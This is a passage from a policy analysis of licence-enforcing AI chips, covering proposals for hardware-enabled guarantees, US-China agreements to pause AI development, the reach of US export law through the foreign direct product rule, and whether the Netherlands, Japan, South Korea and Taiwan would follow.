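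These events show that China will turn away American chips that its own companies want, but not that it does so because it fears a kill switch. Beijing also wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, as AsiaOne notes, and the rule about keeping chips outside the mainland fits that aim better. An American kill switch would work just as well on a Chinese company's chips abroad, whereas limiting imports protects Chinese chipmakers. The same regulator had failed the American memory maker Micron in a security review in May 2023, long before the dispute over the H20, and some of China's critical infrastructure operators then had to remove Micron's products. China might therefore refuse many American chips even without a mandate, although a real switch would give it a much better reason than a rumoured one.

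If foreign buyers refused licence-enforcing chips, the effect would differ for the two main purposes of a mandate. CNAS's plan to sell more chips abroad under licence would fail. A soft pause would be weakened only if the refusing country could replace the chips. If it couldn't, it would have less AI compute, and no more unlicensed chips would be running than before. The trust argument against a pause therefore depends on the substitution argument, and in China's case on how many accelerators Chinese factories can produce.

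Distrust would be greatest if the United States alone issued the licences and could refuse them chip by chip, as in Petrie's scheme, because in a crisis it could stop China's accelerators and keep its own running. Licences would be a poor weapon if all devices used identical signatures, since withholding them would stop American chips too, unless the United States had a large reserve of chips that needed no licence. China could also hold one of the signing keys. If every keyholder had to sign, the United States could not secretly license its own chips during a pause. But China could then halt every licensed data centre in America, and Congress might find that as hard to accept as China finds American control over its chips.

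Sharing the keys also would not rule out a second, hidden switch. Chinese officials would still be buying an American-designed chip, so they would want to examine its circuits and firmware before trusting it. Petrie's proposal to photograph the insides of sample chips could help, if Nvidia and the US government were willing to let Chinese inspectors see them.

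## The case for licensing chips only by agreement with China

A third position is that licence-enforcing chips are worth building, but that one group of countries could not use them to pause AI worldwide. China makes its own accelerators, and unless Beijing orders Huawei to add a licence check, those chips will increase the share of computing power outside the licensing system and limit how much a pause can slow AI development. A pause that bound only American companies might also achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On this view, China has to help write the rules and hold some of the licensing keys from the start.

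Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody can build it safely. Their paper contains a full draft treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could support such a treaty. Its companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), sets out how rival governments could share control of that hardware.

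### Rules signed by several governments

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can record the work, sign statements about it and, if governments want, block it. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, both chips erase their secret keys, and the accelerator can destroy itself by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Governments can change the rules by updating the firmware. One rule might stop any training run above a set size unless the model passes safety tests.

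Each guarantee processor would leave the factory with the public keys of several governments. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, new rules take effect only if all of these governments sign them, and every device gets the same rules. The rules expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chip locks unless its owner has installed a newer version.

If the chips always needed every government's signature, any one government could stop them all by refusing to sign, as in Buterin's proposal. Aarne and Petrie consider this dangerous because a government could demand concessions in return for its signature. Worse, a government that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everybody else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of the governments, or even a single one, extend the existing rules when negotiations over new ones fail.

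If the United States and China are the only keyholders, a licence extension must require either both signatures or just one. If both must sign, each country can shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signature. If one signature is enough, a pause happens only when both stop signing, and either could cheat by secretly signing an extension for its own chips. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but a government could claim that any that didn't report had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and cannot issue conflicting ones, though they leave the details to further research.

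Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the single-country veto but limiting it to chips used for AI research. Chips that run existing services would fall back on permanent basic rules, so a dispute between governments would halt the development of new models without cutting off a hospital's AI services. This would address much of the concern about accidental shutdowns, but the chip would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, which they expect to be very hard in early versions.

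### The fear of a hidden key

The fear of a hidden switch has some history. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing a design helps, but a subtle weakness can still go unnoticed, especially in the physical enclosure, where engineers can prove little mathematically. Aarne and Petrie would prefer experts from both sides to design the system together and justify every choice to one another.

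If the two sides cannot work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor and every accelerator could carry both. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Neither country could then secretly free its chips from the rules, because the other's processor would still enforce them. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. But the arrangement is weaker against a hidden off-switch. A country that could make its own processor give wrong answers on command could lock the whole device, unless the other processor intercepted the incoming command.

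To guard against tampering at the factory, Aarne and Petrie also want representatives of each bloc on site, cameras, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and random assignment of finished chips to customers. Inspectors would take about one finished device in a thousand for extensive tests, including detailed imaging of the circuits. If *n* chips had been altered, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 10 per cent for 100 altered chips, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99.9 per cent for 10,000. A hidden switch that could cripple a country's AI would have to be in many chips, so sampling should find it if the imaging is good enough. Sampling offers little protection against the theft of a valuable AI model, because one compromised chip may be enough to steal it.

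### What factories and export controls would be for

A bloc that imposes a mandate uses its control of chip factories and chipmaking tools to force the licence check on countries that don't want it. If the check were instead adopted by agreement, members would use that control mainly to keep chips from outsiders and to make leaving the agreement slow.

The MIRI draft shows how this might work. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Inspectors would track new accelerators from memory and processor manufacturing to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. Taiwan would accept the rules without formally joining, as it does with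 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines. Every transfer, even within a member country, would need the council's consent. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce chips for many, so a country might otherwise join, build up an industry and leave. The consent rule means the United States could keep blocking ASML's sales to China, and China could block delivery of a new machine to a factory in Arizona. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

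A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. It is hard to imagine either superpower complying. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to strengthen the rule: kill switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, and chips that need continuing approval from several countries. The treaty text includes neither, although it allows remote deactivation as one way of checking how chips are used. Their draft treaty is the most detailed one, and it does not depend on licence-enforcing chips. It would rely at first on inspectors in the data centres, because they think owners could probably get round today's chip security and that better hardware is another two to five years away.

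However, an agreement would make the hardware easier to build. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most, such as meters inside the chip, are the least developed. He argues that they need only reveal tampering rather than prevent it, which is the standard international nuclear inspectors use. That standard makes sense where inspectors can visit, and China is much more likely to admit them under a treaty it has signed than under an American export rule.

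### Would both sides keep to it?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a government would gain by cheating. The agreement has a value of 1, winning the AI race has a value of *W*, and both losing the race and a catastrophe have a value of 0. The first country to cheat has a chance *p* of winning the race that follows, and *d* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone. Cheating is then worth *W* × *p* × (1 − *d*), and a government does better by keeping the agreement if this is less than 1. The table gives the smallest chance of catastrophe that would deter cheating.

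| Value of winning, compared with the agreement | Cheat wins 60% of the time | Cheat wins 75% of the time | Cheat wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 times | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 times | 44% | 56% | 63% |

Aarne and Petrie emphasise the mildest assumptions, under which a risk of about 10 per cent is enough. The required risk rises quickly if governments care more about winning, and would be higher still if they preferred losing to catastrophe, as most governments surely would. The risk that leaders believe in also matters. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The same calculation applies to joining an agreement, with *p* as a country's chance of winning without one, so the leading country has the least reason to sign. Scher and colleagues admit that their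 treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist.

The model also gives a reason to prefer chips that only report what they are doing over chips that enforce rules. If the chips only report and the United States finds out that China is cheating, American companies can resume work the same day. If the chips enforce the rules and China has secretly learned to unlock its own, American chips stay locked while engineers look for a way to unlock them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. For a soft pause under such an agreement, each government would order its own data centres to stop and use the chips' signed reports to prove that they had.

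Reporting does not help with chips that disappear into a secret data centre. For these, Aarne and Petrie suggest adding licences that any one of the major states can sign, so that a device would be disabled only if all of them refused. This is a much smaller role for licensing than Buterin has in mind, and probably the easiest for rival powers to accept.

### Does American leverage help?

Petrie and colleagues would accept sharing control later rather than from the start. In their scenario, US export rules create the first large market for secure chips, use of the chips reveals their flaws, and an alarming AI incident later persuades governments to cooperate. Foreign experts would then examine the American design, rely on it temporarily and help to replace it. Ansari warns that developing and deploying the mechanisms may take as long as chipmaking stays concentrated, so a government that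 waits for a treaty before starting the engineering may be too late.

In July 2026, as US senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a third bill on chip exports to the annual defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). A week later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). The dispute over chips evidently did not stop the talks, but this does not show that it helped them.

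Withholding goods from China creates leverage only if China wants them and believes it can get them by agreeing. Chips are a weak inducement while Beijing limits its own companies' purchases of them. Chipmaking machines are a stronger one, since Chinese factories buy as many as they can, but the MIRI draft would still let the United States veto those sales. Restrictions written into law are also harder for a president to trade away than ones his own officials can lift.

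China would also gain because an agreement would bind the United States to the same limits, which is worth more to the country that is behind. China would get a veto over the rules, and perhaps access to American models. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could install a model on sealed chips in another country. That country could then use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy or alter it. In return, China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres and might have to accept a cap on its chip production.

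### What governments and the UN have said

Chinese and Western scientists called for international coordination on AI in a joint statement from Beijing in March 2024, comparing the task with avoiding nuclear war. Official talks have moved more slowly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, then said the countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026), which falls far short of offering to share a signing key. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge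 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for something broader. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he said in September that isolated, unverifiable and uneven voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These would come well before any control over chips. Guterres leaves office at the end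 of December.

The Barbados summit also showed a problem with leaving the matter to the United States and China. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Under the MIRI draft, any pool more powerful than 16 H100s would need monitoring, and countries outside the council could only recommend changes to the rules. Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states jointly hold one key. Those states could then veto new rules as a bloc, and with three keyholders instead of two, a majority could keep the chips running when the United States and China disagreed.

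## How far US export law reaches

The United States could begin a mandate without waiting for an agreement, because its export law already covers many chips that no American company designs, makes or ships. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends that law to goods made abroad with certain US technology or tools. Under the version for AI chips, BIS claims authority over nearly every advanced accelerator that moves between or within foreign countries. Export law gives BIS almost no authority over accelerators that American companies buy and use in the United States.

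### How a Taiwanese chip comes under US rules

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the agency jurisdiction over goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts, and some foreign goods made with American technology. All of these are "subject to" the regulations, but a seller needs an export licence only if another rule requires one for the item, the destination, the buyer or the use.

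The FDPR for AI chips has a product test and a destination test. A chip can pass the product test if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as circuit-design software. It can also pass if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself a product of listed US technology. BIS counts any equipment essential to production as a major component, including testing equipment. One American-designed inspection machine on the production line can therefore be enough, even if it was built outside the United States.

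The chip must also be in a category of advanced chips that BIS controls. BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a chip with a third of its performance still exceeds the threshold. BIS sets a lower threshold for small, dense chips.

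A chip meets the destination test if the seller knows that it is going to "any location worldwide", so the test excludes almost nothing. TSMC's factories use American machines, so any sufficiently powerful accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan is subject to US rules, whoever designed it.

The older de minimis rule brings a product under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. For example, this rule would cover the sale of a $1 million European machine containing $200,000 of controlled American parts to Iran, but not to India. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part counts only if sending it by itself to the same destination would require an export licence or a formal exception.

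A Taiwanese accelerator with South Korean memory may contain no controlled American parts, so the de minimis rule would not cover it, but the FDPR does. BIS has also removed the de minimis allowance in some cases where manufacturers could use it to avoid the controls. For some chipmaking machines bound for China, a single American chip inside brings the whole machine under US export law.

### From Huawei to every destination

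BIS has expanded the FDPR repeatedly since 2020. The table gives the main versions, with their scope as of August 2026.

| Introduced | Foreign goods covered, if made with listed US technology | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Any item | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| February 2022 | Most goods on the US control list, and some others | Russia and Belarus |
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | China at first, anywhere since January 2025 |
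| October 2022 | Any item | Supercomputers in China, and listed Chinese organisations |
| December 2024 | Listed chipmaking machines | China and other countries under a US arms embargo |

The first version of the Huawei rule, in May 2020, covered chips that Huawei had designed. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* describes how the agency extended the rule that August to other goods whenever Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped shipping to it in September, although Huawei had been its second-largest customer. Seagate, an American-run maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei after its two competitors had stopped. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty over about 7.4 million drives, which it had made abroad using inspection equipment that brought them under the rule.

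BIS then modelled other versions of the rule on the Huawei one, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. It announced the rules for Russia and Belarus less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine. In October 2022 it targeted Chinese AI with the advanced computing and supercomputer rules, and Nvidia responded by designing versions of its chips with slower connections for the Chinese market. BIS extended the controls to those versions a year later. Since 17 November 2023 it has also required a licence to export accelerators to any company headquartered in China, even if the company's data centre is elsewhere, according to BIS guidance (2026).

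The December 2024 rules extended the same idea to the machines that make chips. A foreign machine can fall under them just because it contains a chip from a factory that uses US technology, which is true of almost any modern machine. BIS left out machines from countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, and ASML said its 2025 sales forecast was unchanged.

The widest expansion came in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the AI-chip FDPR to the whole world and required an export licence for nearly every country. It also treated a foreign data centre as a plant and the AI model trained there as the plant's product, so a developer would have needed permission to send some models abroad. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that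 it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of it. But BIS kept the FDPR's worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over far more sales than it requires licences for, and a future mandate could cover those other sales too.

### A European chip sold to Brazil

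Suppose a European company designs an accelerator as powerful as an H100, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Brazilian company buys it. The chip is subject to US rules because TSMC used American machines to make it. Sending it from Taiwan to Brazil is a re-export, BIS's term for a shipment between two foreign countries. BIS treats goods in transit as bound for their final destination, so the shipment would still count as a re-export to Brazil if it stopped in Rotterdam on the way.

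Since 19 November 2026 the seller has also needed an export licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires one for accelerators going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. If the Brazilian buyer belonged to an American company such as Microsoft, the seller would only have to meet reporting requirements.

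A sale to Chile would normally need no export licence, though the chip would still be subject to US rules. Exceptions include sales to a buyer with its headquarters in China, and sales to a data centre that will supply Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

For the sale to Brazil, BIS could require a licence-enforcing chip without amending its rules. It could attach the condition to each export licence, or announce that it would refuse applications for chips without the feature. It already uses its review policy in a similar way. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200-class chips going to China with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, including that the chip already be on sale in the United States.

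BIS would have to amend its export rules in several ways to put a condition on sales to every country. It would have to restore the worldwide export licence requirement that it has just rescinded, and end the exemption for American-owned buyers. It would also have to withdraw standing permissions like the one that BIS (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates in July, which lets the government and approved companies there receive advanced chips without an export licence. It would also need to define the licence check in technical terms, so that a laboratory could test whether a chip met the definition. BIS could then exempt chips that did from the licence requirement, so that sellers would not have to apply for every shipment.

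As a possible short cut, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list that includes Brazil after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But BIS justified that list by the risk of diversion, and would struggle to justify adding Germany on the same grounds.

BIS can make such changes quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. A later administration can reverse them almost as quickly, as one did with the 2025 rule within four months. This ease of reversal is a serious weakness because CNAS estimates that the engineering would take 18 months to four years, and chip designers would be spending money on a requirement that might disappear before they finished.

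### Chips that are already abroad

Chips already sold are harder to regulate. Within a foreign country, BIS regulates a "transfer", which it defines as a change in an item's end user or end use. The November rule applies this definition unusually broadly. A foreign data centre that begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold needs an export licence, although no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

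BIS had taken a much narrower view of its powers over computing services. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule still does not cover most cloud computing, but it shows that BIS is willing to regulate what owners do with accelerators years after delivery. Officials might argue that running a chip without a valid authorisation is also a new end use. That would stretch the term considerably, since the owner may be doing the same work as before.

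Controlling firmware updates is more promising. Sending software out of the United States is an export, so BIS could require Nvidia to get permission before sending firmware updates to accelerators abroad, and grant it only for updates that add the licence check. Owners could refuse to install these updates, but they would then miss security fixes and improvements.

### Chips that never leave the United States

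BIS's definitions of export and re-export don't cover shipments of accelerators from Taiwan to a data centre in Texas, or from TSMC's factory in Arizona to Ohio. A condition on exports alone would therefore leave out too much of the world's AI compute for a soft pause to work.

There are a few exceptions to this gap. Some manufacturers build accelerators into servers in Mexico before sending them to American customers. Shipping the chips from Taiwan to Mexico is a re-export, so BIS could in principle require the licence check there, though companies could avoid the condition by assembling the servers in Texas. Designers might also put the licence-checking circuits in every chip, because a second version costs money, but they could leave the check switched off for American customers.

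The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. Congress, has the same gap, because its location checks apply only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

The president has other powers, but none fits the purpose well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The regulations on BIS's jurisdiction already cite the Act alongside the export control statutes, as BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* shows. A president might use the Act to block imports of accelerators that lack the check, but it would be a poor basis for regulating a sale between two American companies. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find new powers in the Act, and held in *Learning Resources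 v. Trump* (2026) that it does not authorise tariffs.

The Commerce Department's rules on information-technology supply chains are based on the same Act. They let the department ban technology from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia, or set conditions on its use. In 2024 the department used them to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The rules could keep Huawei's accelerators out of American data centres, but they would not cover an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan, because neither Nvidia nor the manufacturer is under an adversary's control. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, which could cover the Taiwanese chip but not one made in Arizona.

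A new statute could cover all of these chips. Congress has required built-in controls in American products before. In 1994 it ordered telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a warrant could tap them, and in 1996 it required most new televisions to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes. Congress could also write the FDPR's coverage of AI chips into law, since BIS can repeal its own regulations but not a statute. It did this for the FDPR's coverage of Iran in 2024, in legislation that BIS's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains.

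### Whether an export licence can dictate a design

Export rules have determined the design of American products before. For much of the 1990s the US government generally allowed companies to export encryption software only if its keys were short enough to break. Netscape therefore offered a browser with weaker encryption abroad than at home. From the end of 1996, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys. The government had abandoned this policy by 2000 under pressure from industry. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the old weak keys.

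This is a close but discouraging precedent for supporters of a licence-enforcing condition. Companies changed their products to get permission to export, but they could reserve the restricted design for foreign customers, and the weakness remained for fifteen years after the policy ended.

BIS now acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites the agency's powers under the Act to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers, and to take any other action needed to carry out the Act, unless another law prohibits it. These powers easily cover a condition that helps keep chips away from smugglers. The Act's stated purposes include limiting other countries' military potential and furthering American foreign policy. A switch meant to protect everyone from AI, including American AI, fits those purposes less well.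 But the Act also allows controls that fulfil the United States' declared international obligations, so BIS would have a much stronger case if the country had first signed an agreement on pausing AI.

Companies would find it hard to challenge BIS in court. The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. It also exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review, in which a company can ask a court to strike down a rule as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce had no power to restrict its purchases over allegations of forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction. It held that the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal authority, and that the company was unlikely to succeed.

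Companies could still bring constitutional claims. They could also argue that Congress must clearly authorise an agency decision of such economic importance, a principle the Supreme Court has used against several large regulations. A rule that let one agency switch off most of the world's AI chips would clearly be open to this challenge. The argument would be weaker against a condition on sales to five countries, and judges have traditionally given the government more freedom in foreign affairs than in domestic policy.

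### Foreign laws against obeying US rules

Other governments can forbid their companies to comply with US export law. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits European companies from obeying certain US laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets the companies recover damages from those who enforce these laws. The statute does not list BIS's export regulations, but the European Commission could propose adding them. Rules that China adopted in 2021 allow its commerce ministry to order companies to disregard foreign laws that interfere with their trade with third countries.

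Under BIS's regulations, a company that obeys US rules must still obey foreign law, and obeying foreign law does not excuse breaking US rules. When the two conflict, the company has to decide which government could hurt it more. For TSMC that is fairly clearly the United States, because TSMC needs American machines, software and customers, and it gave up Huawei's business when BIS required it to. A European order might bind the company that designed the chip for Brazil, but it would be of little use if TSMC refused to make the chip.

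Retaliation has worked better than blocking laws. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies, including the Huawei version of the FDPR, to any business they owned at least half of. The following month China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments then agreed a truce, and BIS suspended its rule for a year from November 2025, later extending the suspension to 10 January 2027. China thus won a suspension by threatening supplies, which a foreign company would have had little chance of winning in an American court.

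Allies object to the FDPR as well. Stanciuc reports that in November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry responded to the MATCH Act by calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". A licence-enforcing mandate would intrude further than most such measures because it would affect chips that European companies design, sell and use entirely outside the United States.

A small test could answer several of the open legal questions. BIS could require the licence check for one shipment of non-American accelerators to Brazil or one of the other four listed countries. This would show whether the seller would build the feature, sue or give up the sale, and whether its own government would tell it to refuse. A lawsuit might produce the first ruling on a condition of this kind. The test would not answer questions about chips used in American data centres, for which Congress would have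 to pass a law.

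## Whether the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would follow

The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a legal claim over accelerators from Taiwan, but TSMC and many of its suppliers are also subject to other governments. The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chipmaking machines, South Korea is home to the two largest makers of HBM, and Taiwan has jurisdiction over TSMC. All four have gone along with restrictions on sales to China, partly because the United States asked. A mandate for licence-enforcing chips would differ from those restrictions because their own companies, universities and armed forces would have to use chips built to an American specification. Nobody has yet asked them to accept this, so their record on China is the closest available evidence of whether they would.

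### The Netherlands

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship a controlled machine out of the European Union. EUV machines are on a list of sensitive goods that 42 countries maintain through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the government needed no new law to keep them from China. After American lobbying, it let ASML's export licence for a sale to SMIC expire in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese customer.

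DUV machines were harder to control because Wassenaar adds goods to its list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. However, EU law lets a member state control goods outside the list on grounds of public security. In early 2023 a Dutch minister warned that the country would not summarily accept new American restrictions, according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*. Within about two months the government announced its own restrictions. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed an export licence for its more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through water. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, a commentary from a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, blames the restrictions on American pressure and says Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

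In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, this time without waiting for Dutch agreement. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said she would raise the matter with the European Union, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained the right to decide on these sales by introducing its own export licence requirement for both models, which the South China Morning Post describes as aligning Dutch rules with the American ones. ASML expected no change to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*.

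The export controls cost ASML less than one might expect. China's share of its sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024, because Chinese factories bought large numbers of the machines they could still get. In 2025 the share was 33 per cent of €32.7 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The controls also exposed the wider Dutch economy to some risk of retaliation. Three days after the Dutch published their rules in June 2023, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. But the Dutch government has never had to accept a deep cut in ASML's Chinese sales, so its record is little evidence of whether it would.

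### Japan

Japan's main toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, supplies nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers on EUV production lines. Japanese companies also make most of the light-sensitive chemicals those lines use. The trade ministry can restrict both under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act by changing a ministerial order, which is much quicker than passing a law.

In July 2023, Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The order gives easier terms to 42 friendly countries. China is not one of them, but the order does not name it, which allowed Japan to say that it was not singling out any country. In 2024, Japan extended its controls to certain electron microscopes for examining chips and to the technology behind the newest kind of transistor.

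As with ASML, demand for older equipment raised China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue, from about a quarter to more than 40 per cent in the financial year after the announcement. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, complained to Congress that other countries were "backfilling", or making the sales that American companies had to give up. According to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2025), he threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not fall in line.

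### South Korea

South Korea did not copy the Dutch and Japanese tool controls in 2023. It has a list of strategic goods, and a separate law requires companies to report transfers of important memory technology or ask permission for them. But it has mostly left restrictions on China to the United States. When China barred Micron from some of its infrastructure in 2023, American politicians urged the South Korean government to stop Samsung and SK hynix from taking Micron's customers. A South Korean vice-minister replied that the companies would decide for themselves. In December 2024 BIS extended US rules to South Korean HBM bound for China.

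Samsung and SK hynix have more to lose in China than ASML does, because they own factories there. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM (working memory) in Wuxi. These factories need American machines and parts. When the United States restricted tool exports in October 2022, it gave both companies a one-year exemption, which it made indefinite a year later.

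In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the indefinite permissions at the end of the year. It said it would grant export licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them. At the end of December the companies received approvals for 2026. The factories stayed open, but their owners now need US approval every year.

South Korean officials already know that the United States can turn a lasting permission into a temporary one, even for an ally whose companies have done nothing to forfeit it. The owner of a licence-enforcing chip would also depend on a temporary permission, one that had to be renewed more often. If the United States promised never to withhold chip licences from allies, South Korean officials would have good reason to ask what made the promise binding.

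### Taiwan

Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and has no defence treaty with it, so it is probably the least able of the four to refuse. Its export controls have tended to follow American ones. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to a list of customers that Taiwanese companies need permission to send strategic goods to. TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei almost five years earlier because of US rules. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, after researchers found a TSMC processor in a Huawei accelerator.

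Taiwan could use its export law to extend a mandate to chips shipped from Taiwan to American data centres. BIS's export powers do not cover these shipments, but for Taiwan they are exports. If Taiwan added accelerators to its list of controlled goods and granted export licences only for chips that enforce licences, the condition would apply to American buyers too. Only chips made at TSMC's factory in Arizona and those kept in Taiwan would not be covered.

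Taiwan relies on the United States for protection, so it would be very unlikely to require licence checks in chips for American use unless the American government asked. A president who wanted the checks in those chips but could not get a statute through Congress might ask Taiwan to require them. American companies would almost certainly fight this, and Taiwan would be taking sides in a dispute within the United States.

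### From requests to a deadline

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that intend to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration at the launch, while the Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the meeting without signing. The declaration sets out shared aims, such as keeping sensitive technology away from countries of concern, but it creates no common export rules and does not deal with controls built into chips. The group could be a place to propose a licence check, but joining does not commit a country to accept one.

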